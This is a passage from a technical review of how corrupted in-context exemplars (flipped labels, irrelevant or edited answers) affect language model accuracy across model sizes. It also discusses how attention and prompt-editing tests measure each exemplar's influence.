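In the GeoQuery table, too, the same error rate can have very different effects depending on the kind of error. With random selection and 60% errors, irrelevant answers cut the score in half, while related ones lowered it by less than 2 points. On a set of science questions, the score was 68.2 with a clean pool, 49.5 with related errors, and 28.2 with irrelevant ones.

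Irrelevant errors did more harm than related ones, and the content of the errors is a better explanation for this than different weights. A wrong database query still shows the model what a database query looks like, whereas an answer from another task does not. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that related errors help the model recognise the task. Different weights are an unlikely explanation because the two conditions corrupted only the answers. The inputs were equally similar to the queries, so kernel regression would give the exemplars the same weights in both conditions. A model could still give less weight to an implausible answer, but then the irrelevant errors should have done less harm than the related ones.

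*Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025) found that labels generated by a model gave better results than randomly perturbed labels with the same accuracy. A model's own mistakes probably fall on ambiguous cases, where a wrong label contradicts the ordinary rule less strongly. *PICLe* (2024), a study of finding named entities in text, found that removing entities from the demonstrations' answers did more harm than adding extra ones. Answers with missing entities may teach the model to leave entities out. Both explanations are guesses based on the content of the errors, and differences in the demonstrations' weight could also contribute.

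Task difficulty also matters. When Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to all 16 exemplars in a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 79.0% to 69.6% on simple problems and from 50.5% to 28.2% on complex ones. The effective share was 100% in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

At lower ratios, weight and content are harder to separate. Collecting the terms in *m* turns the extended formula, where *s* is the relative support that a corrupted exemplar gives the right answer, into

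log-odds = *b* + Λ(1 − *m*(1 − *s*))

Only the product *m*(1 − *s*) affects the answer. Flipped labels with *s* = −1 and *m* = 20% do the same damage as irrelevant exemplars with *s* = 0 and *m* = 40%. Changing the wrong answers while keeping the inputs fixed, as Gao and colleagues did, mainly tests *s*. To test *m*, an experiment would change only how closely the corrupted exemplar resembles the query, keeping its error and the other exemplars fixed.

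## Model size

In many of the comparisons by Qiu and colleagues, larger language models lost less accuracy from corrupted exemplars than smaller ones did, even though larger models follow flipped labels more readily. In the formula for flipped labels, model size could affect the prior *b*, the total context evidence Λ, and the weights that determine the effective share *m*. Accuracy depends on all three, so a difference in accuracy between a small and a large model does not show which of them changed.

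### Who follows flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei et al. (2023) gave models from five families prompts with 16 exemplars per class and flipped a growing proportion of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models lost little accuracy and often stayed at or above chance.

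A second test replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings don't help with the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. The large models had evidently learned more from the input-label pairs.

The boundary between small and large models is less clear. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters fell only to that of random guessing. Wei and colleagues classed all these models as small because they behaved like small models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. The PaLM family is a better comparison because its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with all labels flipped, while the versions trained to follow instructions never fell below random guessing.

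Flipped labels can affect small models too. Kossen and colleagues found that flipping usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse on tasks they could do with normal labels. A model's predictions can shift substantially toward the flipped rule without the model adopting it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels at all. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was zero in every test. But the measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can be both "positive" and "negative", so even a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero.

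The accuracies in the same paper are more informative. With clean demonstrations, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label for 92.5% of film-review sentences. With eight flipped demonstrations, it gave the true label for 47.4% and the flipped label for 52.6%, an approximately even split between the two rules.

One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Accuracy was still falling at eight, and Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations in their two-label tasks. With more demonstrations, the same model's accuracy might have fallen well below 50%, so the result may reflect the short prompts as much as model size.

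### How the prior and the evidence grow

Gao and Gao made a cleaner comparison by running their paired test, with natural and swapped label words, on four base models from the Qwen3 family. Both margins in the table are measured toward the label the demonstrations supported, so Λ is half their sum and *b* is half their difference. The last column gives the tipping share, calculated with the earlier formula.

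| Qwen3 model | Margin, natural labels (nats) | Margin, flipped labels | Λ | *b* | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | never reached |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 96% |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 94% |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 87% |

Both parts grew with model size. The part that follows the demonstrations was 3.6 times as large in the 8B model as in the 0.6B model, and the part that follows word meaning was 2.6 times as large. The largest model therefore had the strongest prior but still followed the flipped labels most.

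The margin also grew with model size when the labels were meaningless symbols such as "foo" and "bar". It rose from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 2.43 in the largest, an increase that word meaning cannot explain.

Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time. Some heads suppress the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model to 4.0 in the 8B model. The values of *b* in the table show what remains after this suppression, so a larger model may encode much more about the words than its *b* indicates.

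The 8B Qwen3 model favoured the flipped labels after 12 demonstrations, whereas GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was only at chance accuracy after 32. The tasks were different, but the smaller model's much stronger response to the flipped labels suggests that training matters as well as size.

Instruction training had a simpler effect here than in PaLM. In the instruct version of Qwen3 4B, the demonstration part (7.30 nats) and the word-meaning part (6.75 nats) were both about 2.5 times as large as in the base model. Their ratio hardly changed, so the tipping share rose only from 94% to 96%.

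### Where larger models lose less

Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to all eight exemplars and shuffled the premises, but left the answers correct. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on the logic problems, in percentage points.

| Family | Model | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| | 70B | −1.2 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | −0.2 | −4.4 |
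| | 14B | −2.8 | −6.9 |
| | 32B | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| | 72B | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B | −5.9 | +1.5 |
| | 4B | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| | 31B | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| | 9B | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| | 27B | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Qiu and colleagues call the effect strongly scale dependent. Gemma 4 on medium problems fits that description well, but several other comparisons don't. Their main text gives losses relative to each model's own clean score, which makes small models look worse. On hard problems, for example, the reported loss is 10.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1% for the 70B model, but the two are nearly the same in percentage points. The main text also leaves out Qwen2.5 7B, which lost less than the 14B model at both levels. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

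Bad exemplars can lower a model's accuracy only if exemplars affect its answers. On hard problems, clean exemplars raised the accuracy of the 2B Gemma 4 model by less than 4 points and did not improve the 2B Qwen3.5 model, so there was little gain for bad exemplars to remove. The 31B Gemma 4 model also gained nothing from clean exemplars, because it already got 87.3% right without any. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 14B one gained the most from clean exemplars (18 points) and lost the most when the exemplars were edited.

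Model size had no consistent effect in the arithmetic problems, where the edits added irrelevant numbers. Llama 2 7B lost accuracy on both simple and complex problems. On the simple problems, the 13B model gained 1.5 points and the 70B model lost 6.4. Neither of these larger models lost accuracy on the complex problems.

The film reviews show the largest differences between model sizes. With all 32 exemplars edited, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 100.0%. The Gemma 4 models scored 83.2%, 94.6% and 99.9%, in order of size. In the Llama 2 family, though, the larger model did worse, with 97.3% for 13B and 87.6% for 70B. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the 70B model's standard deviation of 11.8 points over 100 runs gives its average a standard error of only about 1.2 points.

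The results on edited queries offer a clue. This table shows how accuracy changed between all-clean and all-edited prompts:

| Model | Original queries | Edited queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −43.1 | +40.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −2.7 | +14.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | −12.4 | +29.0 |

The 13B model changed least on both kinds of query and the 7B model changed most. The 13B model may therefore be robust because it responds less to the edits in general, not only when they are unhelpful. Qwen2.5 32B was robust in a more useful way, since the edited exemplars helped it greatly on the edited queries and did not reduce its accuracy on the original ones.

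### How many flipped labels a model tolerates

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, looked for the point at which flipped labels become too many. They tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters on film reviews and on a task of labelling texts "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". A model's tolerance is the highest fraction of flipped labels at which its accuracy stays above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 instruct models on the safety task:

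| Model | Layers | Width of each attention head | Tolerance, 4 demonstrations | Tolerance, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 64 | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5B | 28 | 128 | 40% | 51% |
| 3B | 36 | 128 | 60% | 59% |
| 7B | 28 | 128 | 57% | 47% |

Tolerance rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. With eight demonstrations, the 7B model did worse than the 1.5B model. In the Pythia family, the 1.4B model tolerated 31% and the 6.9B model 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that parameter count predicts tolerance poorly and that attention head width and layer count predict it better. This fits the Qwen2.5 results, but in the Cerebras-GPT family, a 24-layer model tolerated 20% while a 12-layer model with the same head width tolerated 30%.

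Accuracy with clean demonstrations predicted tolerance much better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. This correlation follows partly from the definition of tolerance. A model that starts below 70% accuracy has no tolerance, and one that starts at 71%, like Pythia 6.9B, can lose only about one point. The measurements are also rough. One label in a prompt of four is 25% of the labels, and the paper describes flipping at most half of the labels but reports tolerances of up to 60%.

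On film reviews, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had a tolerance of 60% with four demonstrations, as high as that of the 3B model on the safety task. Its accuracy was 18 times less sensitive to flipped labels on film reviews than on the safety task. Zhang and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness" because the model could classify the reviews from its training and hardly used the demonstrations.

### Two theories, opposite conclusions

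Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, proposed that larger models use more features of the input and therefore take in more noise. They analysed two simplified models:

- The first has one layer and one head of linear attention, a version of attention that leaves out the usual exponential function. It learns to predict numbers from examples related by a linear rule. Its size is the rank of the matrix that compares examples with the query, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use.
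- The second has two layers and several heads, and learns a classification task whose labels depend on whether a hidden count is odd or even. Its size is the number of heads.

In the linear case, the best model of rank *r* provably keeps only the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger model also keeps directions that carry less information about the answer but still add noise.

When a model pretrained on long prompts sees *M* examples whose labels contain random errors with variance *σ*², each direction it keeps adds about *σ*²/*M* to the variance of its prediction, however little that direction matters. With 16 examples and *σ*² = 1, the noise variance of the prediction is about 0.25 for a model with four directions and 0.5 for a model with eight.

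But flipped labels differ from random errors. The linear model's prediction is a sum of the example labels, each multiplied by a similarity score, so reversing the sign of every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the rank. The model also has no prior toward one answer, because the tasks in its pretraining average to zero. In this theory, even the smallest model would follow a completely flipped rule, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues observed.

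The 2026 results also do not support the prediction that noise distracts larger models more, at least as a general rule. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all 32 film-review exemplars with irrelevant filler, the Llama 2 models scored 85.6%, 95.8% and 99.0%, from smallest to largest. The logic results mostly show the same pattern, though less clearly. The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT results do fit the prediction, since the larger models tolerated fewer flipped labels, but those larger models also had lower clean accuracy.

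Zhang and colleagues also analysed a single layer of linear attention, and they reached the opposite conclusion. Their theorem imagines an adversary who can replace the expected tasks with others up to a distance *D* away. For *N* examples with inputs of dimension *d* and attention heads of width *h*, the worst-case error is at most

ordinary error + *C*₁*D*√(*d*/*h*) + *C*₂*D*²/√*N* + a term that shrinks like 1/*N*

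where *C*₁ and *C*₂ do not depend on *D*, *h* or *N*. The tolerable distance grows with the square root of the head width, so doubling it takes heads four times as wide.

The width of a head limits the rank of its comparison matrix, so the two papers use nearly the same measure of size in nearly the same model. Their conclusions differ because they study different threats. Shi and colleagues study labels that contain errors, and a model that follows its examples closely also follows the errors. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary changes the task, but the examples demonstrate the new task correctly and the query belongs to it too, so the model should follow the examples closely. No example is corrupted in the sense used here, so the theorem gives no limit on how many bad examples a prompt can contain.

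The theorem also supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. It gives an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit for small models does not prove that they do worse. The factor √(*d*/*h*), which lowers the limit for wider models, comes from a scaling assumption in the proof. The sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues derive from their regression model depends on the number of examples and the strength of the prior, but not on the width.

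### How more evidence can both protect and mislead

The formula for flipped labels, *b* + Λ(1 − 2*m*), can account for both findings without any change in the weights. Increasing Λ raises the log-odds when the flipped exemplars have less than half of the influence, because the clean exemplars then outweigh them by a larger amount. It lowers the log-odds when the flipped exemplars have more than half.

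The values that Gao and Gao measured for their smallest and largest Qwen3 models give these log-odds:

| Effective share of flipped exemplars | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.17 | 6.75 |
| 25% | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.85 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.03 | −1.05 |

The larger model is further from an error than the smaller one until about 81% of the demonstrations are corrupted, and closer to one after that. It would therefore look safer in an experiment that flips up to half of the labels, but easier to mislead in one that flips all of them. *Bigger Is Safer* mostly tests prompts with up to half of the labels flipped, while the most striking figures from Wei and colleagues come from fully flipped prompts.

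"Robust" can also mean either that a model's log-odds fall slowly or that they start high. Each percentage point of flipped influence lowers the log-odds by 0.078 nats in the 8B model and 0.021 nats in the 0.6B model. The larger model therefore reacts almost four times as strongly, but its log-odds start much higher. Only the first and last rows are measured, and the rows between them are linear interpolations of the log-odds.

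The edited film reviews need a different explanation, because their labels are correct. When all the exemplars are edited, the extended formula gives log-odds of *b* + *s*Λ, where *s* is how much an edited exemplar supports the right answer relative to a clean one. Llama 3.1 70B could have kept its perfect score because it had a stronger prior or a higher *s*, and the accuracy figures fit either explanation. Its *s* could be higher if larger models are better at recognizing that "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" follows the same rule as an ordinary negative review.

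### Coin flips and overconfidence

Coin flips allow a more direct test of how far evidence moves a model, because probability theory gives the right answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a sequence of 100 flips and asked for a prediction after each one. If the model starts with no preference about the coin's bias, the correct probability of heads is

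(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 76/102, or about 0.75.

The smaller models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when the correct value was much more moderate. On the log-odds scale, a model that answers 0.95 instead of 0.75 has moved 2.9 nats from even odds instead of 1.1. This pattern looks like Λ growing with model size, in line with the Qwen3 results.

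A prompt in which a quarter of the labels are flipped resembles a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time. Overestimating the probability of the more common outcome is a fault when predicting the coin, but it could help with corrupted labels, because an overconfident model would give the correct label more reliably than one that matches the proportions.

Gupta and colleagues found no clear effect of size in their coin-flip test. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often slightly worse than the smaller ones at learning a coin's bias from examples. Size also made little difference to the models' prior preference for heads.

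The two studies may not conflict, because Gupta and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones, not whether the model moved too little or too far. If the correct probability is 0.75, answers of 0.60 and 0.90 count as equally wrong. Pythia models are also older and not instruction-tuned, whereas Samanta and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. Whatever the reason, Λ does not grow with size in every model family and every task.

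### Whether size changes the weights

There is good evidence that the prior and the total evidence change with model size. The Qwen3 measurements separate the two, and the results with meaningless labels confirm the growth in Λ. Without demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B solved 57.3% of the medium logic problems and the 70B model solved 74.3%, which is further evidence that the prior changes. The evidence about how models of different sizes divide influence among exemplars is much weaker.

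Gao and Gao used prompts in which either all the labels were natural or all were flipped. The effective share is therefore 0% or 100%, however unequal the exemplars' weights are. The same is true of the prompts in *Semantic Anchors*. Gao and Gao found that larger models spread label reading over more attention heads, but this doesn't show how influence is divided among exemplars.

Differences in *m* cannot be the main reason the same nominal ratio affects large and small models differently, although Qiu and colleagues suggest this explanation. In their results, with 25% of the film-review exemplars edited, Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.4% and the 70B model 99.9%. With 100% edited, the scores were 66.0% and 100.0%. The gap is by far the widest where *m* is 100% for both models, so the prior, the total evidence or the support *s* must account for it.

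The placement experiment comes closest to isolating how much weight each position in the prompt receives. With 28 exemplars edited, moving the edits from the start of the prompt to the end lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 12 points, while the 70B model scored 98.2% and 98.3% in the two arrangements. The larger model may weight the positions more evenly, but a stronger prior could produce the same scores. It also lost so little accuracy in either arrangement that unequal weights would be hard to detect.

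Comparing log-odds would avoid this problem. Suppose that flipping the labels of three exemplars one at a time lowers a small model's log-odds by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 nats, and a large model's by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The total evidence is three times as large in the large model, but the exemplars' weights are 25%, 25% and 50% in both. If the large model's drops were 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, its total would still be 1.2 nats, but the third exemplar would have 83% of the weight.

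## Attention and influence inside the model

Measuring how each exemplar changes the log-odds takes at least one extra model run per exemplar. Attention would be a convenient substitute because a single run produces all of it. A transformer holds a state, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or word-piece) and updates these states layer by layer. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a key and a value for every token so far. The key determines what fraction of its attention the head gives that token, and the value is the information the head copies. The fractions are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value by its fraction, adds up the results and passes the total to the current token's state.

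An exemplar has many attention values. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads, and each head gives a separate fraction of its attention to every token in the exemplar. Heads also attend to the instructions and the query, so the fractions for the exemplars do not sum to 1. To get something like an exemplar weight, researchers have to add or average the attention over tokens and heads.

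### Why attention might work as a proxy

The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so an exemplar can affect the query only through attention. An exemplar that no later token attended to would have no influence.

In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on sorting Ukrainian-language news by topic. The model got 58.3% right without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. Setting the final token's attention to the demonstrations to zero raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, a gain of seven correct answers on 204 test items. The effect is small, and earlier tokens of the query could still take in information from the demonstrations.

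Qiu and colleagues suggest that attention partly explains why larger models are more robust. They edited the last 28 of 32 film-review exemplars, leaving only the first four clean, and mapped the attention to each exemplar. Both the smaller and the larger model attended strongly to the exemplars nearest the query, but the larger model gave the four clean exemplars more attention than the smaller one did.

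That could mean that the larger model identified the clean exemplars as more useful, or only that it attends more to the start of any prompt. A second map with the first four exemplars edited and the rest clean would separate the two explanations. Many heads also put much of their attention on the first token regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Gao and Gao found that the heads that look up labels most sharply put about 35% of their attention on the first token in Qwen3-4B and 42% to 45% in Llama 3.2 3B. If the first token belongs to an exemplar, a map can overstate that exemplar's importance. Smaller models can also make good use of early clean exemplars, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the placement experiment.

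### What the weak correlations test

Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention and the quality of a model's estimates. In each sequence of 100 coin flips, the middle flips came from one coin and the flips at both ends from another. The total attention on the middle flips had a correlation of 0.02 with the position of the model's estimate in the correct Bayesian distribution, where 0 means far too low and 1 far too high. For the outer flips, the correlation was −0.03. For Llama 3.1 8B, the middle flips' share of the attention was also unrelated to the estimate's distance from the correct value.

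These tests measure whether more attention to a group of flips goes with a higher or more accurate estimate, not whether attention to a flip predicts that flip's influence. Suppose a model weighted each flip exactly by its attention, and the two groups were the same size, with 70% heads in the middle and 30% at the ends. Raising the middle group's share of attention from 40% to 60% would raise the estimate from 0.46 to 0.54. If the middle had 30% heads and the ends 70%, the same change would lower the estimate from 0.54 to 0.46. In an equal mix of the two kinds of sequence, the correlation between attention and the estimate would be zero, and every estimate would be equally far from the correct 0.50. Attention would therefore look irrelevant even though it determined the estimate.

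Jiao and colleagues came closer to measuring exemplar weights in their arithmetic task. For each head, they measured the average attention per token from the end of the query to a given demonstration. They then corrupted that demonstration and measured how much the head's output changed relative to its original size. The two measures were only weakly correlated across heads.

This correlation concerns the outputs of single heads, not the model's answer. A head's output can change a lot in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. A head can also attend strongly to a demonstration for its layout, and its output would then barely change when "8 ? 6 = 14" becomes "8 ? 6 = 48".

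For ten models, Ovcharov measured the fraction of the final token's attention that went to the demonstrations instead of the query text, averaged over the last four layers. Across the models, this fraction had a correlation of 0.02 with the accuracy gained from demonstrations. For example, Mistral Nemo 12B had the highest fraction (72%) and gained 26 points, while Mistral 7B had 60% and gained 47.5. The fraction combines attention to all the demonstrations, so it bears more on the total evidence Λ than on any one exemplar's weight. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6.

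Attention could still track exemplar weights despite all three results. Experiments that follow the information through the model give better reasons for doubt.

### Information moves before the query reads it

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, let models process a whole prompt with four demonstrations, then hid some of its tokens from the query's attention. They distinguished content words, stopwords (here including punctuation) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". The demonstrations' labels always stayed visible. The table gives average accuracy and the change in percentage points.

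| Model | Nothing hidden (%) | Content words hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |

The word "Answer:" is the same in every demonstration, so by itself it carries no information about a particular article. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model moves information from the content words into the template tokens and stopwords, and that the query gets it from there. The query's direct attention to the content words therefore understates their influence.

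Influence could also pass from one exemplar to another. Tokens in the fourth exemplar can attend to the third, so attention from the query to the fourth may carry some of the third's influence. This would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that corrupting one exemplar disturbed the model's states most at the next one. Adding up the query's attention by exemplar would then credit the fourth with influence that came from the third.

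### Which heads carry the labels

Gao and Gao mapped the route from demonstrations to answer in three models, using short sentences with two possible labels. In Qwen3-4B, it has these main steps:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "animal" or "food", into the state of the label after it.
2. At the end of the query, two heads do much of the work of encoding the query's own class.
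3. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match.
4. Heads in the last six layers and other late parts of the network turn the copied information into label probabilities, although some of it reaches the output directly.

Keys and values play separate roles. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt. They then took either the keys or the values that the eight sharpest reader heads used at the label tokens and transferred them into a run on the original prompt. Transferring the values moved the margin 2.16 nats toward the swapped answer, while transferring the keys moved it 0.56 nats away. When they instead replaced a sentence with one from the other class, transferring the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and transferring the values raised it by 0.10.

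Flipping a label therefore mainly changes what the readers copy, not how much they attend to the exemplar. This would suit an estimate of *w*ᵢ, which covers the amount of influence and not its direction. Editing a sentence, however, can change the attention itself. If a positive review becomes negative, it no longer matches a positive query, so the readers should attend to it less. Editing the film reviews may have changed their weights in this way.

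A label's share of the readers' attention can differ from its share of influence, because other heads can cancel part of the readers' effect. The readers' preference for later labels adds 0.5 to 0.85 nats from first to last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention of a first label that matches equally well. If the preference grew evenly over 12 equally matching exemplars, the last three would get 30% to 34% of the readers' attention. Corrupting those three would give a nominal ratio of 25%, and the effective share would be 30% to 34% only if influence were proportional to attention.

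However, the heads that suppress the most recent label, which Gao and Gao call brakes, work against this preference and keep the model roughly neutral to order with 12 demonstrations. Disabling the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, while disabling a random set of the same size raised it by 0.22. Disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling a random set of 20 heads raised it by 0.02. A plain average of attention over heads gives the same sign to heads that oppose a label and heads that support it.

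The readers' attention also depends on the prompt as a whole. About 16 heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the readers put most of their attention on the first token instead of the labels. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. An extra demonstration can therefore increase the influence of the others, so a fixed set of weights cannot describe how much each one contributes.

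### Two rules in the same model

When demonstrations conflict, information about both rules persists well into the model's layers. Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect from a model's states whether a given operator appeared in any of four demonstrations. When three demonstrations used one operator and the fourth used another, the probes detected both. The signal emerged mainly in the early and middle layers and then stabilised.

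The probes' confidence does not measure influence. The training labels marked an operator as "present" whether a prompt contained one demonstration of it or four, so the probes were not trained to distinguish a minority rule from a majority one.

A second method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the states of earlier layers to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. For this test, the prompt asked for the operator instead of the result of the sum. Neither rule had noticeable probability in the early layers, and a clear preference formed only in the late ones. In the latest layer of the readout, the correct rule had a probability of 0.532 and the corrupted rule 0.000 when all four demonstrations were clean. With one demonstration corrupted, the probabilities were 0.393 and 0.221.

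The corrupted rule's share of the probability on these two rules is

0.221 / (0.393 + 0.221) = 36%

The nominal ratio was 25%, so the corrupted rule got more than its proportional share of the probability. But 36% is not the effective share *m*, because the answer probability also depends on the prior and on Λ. The log-odds of the correct rule against the corrupted one are ln(0.393/0.221), or about 0.58 nats. With no prior, the additive formula sets these log-odds equal to Λ(1 − 2*m*). They fit a Λ of 1.15 nats with an effective share of 25%, but also a Λ of 7 nats with an effective share of 46%.

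The result on the clean prompt supports the larger Λ. A probability that rounds to 0.000 is below 0.0005, so the clean log-odds are about 7 nats or more. If Λ were 7 and the four demonstrations had equal weights, the corrupted rule would get only about 3% of the probability. Still, 46% is not a measurement of *m*, because the readout probably averages over prompts. The model may have been nearly certain of the corrupted rule on some prompts and of the correct rule on the others, which could produce the same averages without any single prompt having log-odds near 0.58.

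### Switching heads off

Jiao and colleagues identified two kinds of attention head that may lead the model to follow the corrupted rule. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to a position and change their output a lot when the demonstration there is corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct rule over the corrupted one. The table gives the relative change in performance on corrupted arithmetic prompts after switching off eight heads.

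| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +4.91% | +8.41% | −2.34% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.88% | +1.94% | −2.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.12% | +4.34% | −2.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.63% | +2.00% | −2.56% |

Switching off five susceptible heads in Qwen3 0.6B gave the largest gain for that type of head, 10.33%. These gains are relative, so an 11.12% improvement would raise a score of 60% to about 66.7%. The results also vary a lot with the number of heads switched off. In Llama 3.2 3B, switching off five vulnerability heads changed almost nothing (−0.03%), but switching off eight gave the largest gain in the study.

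Switching off the vulnerability heads also made the damage depend less on which position was corrupted. The variance of the accuracy loss across positions fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the model and the number of heads switched off. So some of the unequal influence of positions passes through heads with unequal attention. But Jiao and colleagues had to combine attention with sensitivity to find these heads, and switching a head off removes its whole output, not just its preference for certain positions.

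### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient instead of averaging all heads equally. The score of a piece of text *i* is

score*ᵢ* = sum over heads *h* of *θ*ₕ × (attention of head *h* to *i*)

The method finds the coefficients *θ*ₕ by removing random parts of the context in a set of training examples and recording how the probability of the model's original response changes. It then fits the coefficients to predict those changes. For a new prompt, it needs only the attention from the original run.

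The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every response, even for models where plain averages of attention were quite inaccurate. Attention evidently contains a good deal of information about influence once the heads have suitable coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on documents and on models' written reasoning, so its accuracy on demonstrations is unknown. The scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not exemplar weights without adjustment. Because the coefficients come from removing text, the method can mislead in the same way as removal scores when two exemplars are near-duplicates.

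## Measuring one exemplar's influence by changing the prompt

A more direct way to measure an exemplar's influence is to change the exemplar and run the model again. Let *L* be the model's log-odds for the right answer to one query. A deletion test compares the full prompt with the same prompt without exemplar *i*:

deletion score = *L*(full prompt) − *L*(prompt without *i*)

A swap test leaves the other exemplars in place and replaces a clean exemplar with its corrupted version:

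swap score = *L*(clean prompt) − *L*(prompt with *i* corrupted)

Either test takes 33 model runs for a prompt of 32 exemplars, one for the original prompt and one for each change. Deletion measures how much the answer depends on the exemplar being present. Swapping measures how much harm corrupting the exemplar would do, and it requires a clean and a corrupted version of every exemplar.

### Why deletion and swapping differ

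Deleting an exemplar also changes the rest of the prompt. The prompt gets shorter, which may reduce the total evidence. Deleting exemplar 5 of 32 moves the first four exemplars one place nearer the query and the last 27 one place nearer the start. The label balance changes too, for example from 16 positive and 16 negative labels to 15 and 16.

A swap keeps the number and order of exemplars. It keeps the label balance only if the corrupted version has the same label, as when Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to logic problems. Flipping one label disturbs the balance more than deleting an exemplar does, because it changes a 16–16 split to 15–17 rather than 15–16.

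The two tests can disagree even if none of these side effects matters. For example, four clean exemplars might have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and a total evidence Λ of 4 nats. Deleting one removes its contribution if the model adds up evidence, but leaves the log-odds unchanged if the model averages evidence, because its weight shifts to the remaining exemplars.

| Weight | Deletion score, evidence adds up | Deletion score, evidence averaged | Swap score, label flipped |
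|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |

Swap scores are the same whether the model adds or averages evidence, and dividing each score by their sum gives the weights. Deletion scores give the weights this way only if the model adds evidence. Language models seem to fall somewhere between adding and averaging, so swaps are better for estimating weights.

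A weakness of swaps is that the score also depends on the content of the corruption. In the extended formula, the swap score is Λ*w*ᵢ(1 − *s*), where *s* is the support that the corrupted exemplar still gives the right answer, so two exemplars with equal weights get different scores if one edit is more misleading than the other. Flipping labels avoids most of this problem in a two-label task if an exemplar keeps its weight when its label changes.

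### Scores from many subsets

Deletion and swapping change one exemplar at a time, so they can miss influence that depends on which other exemplars are present. Three other methods run the model on many subsets of the exemplars.

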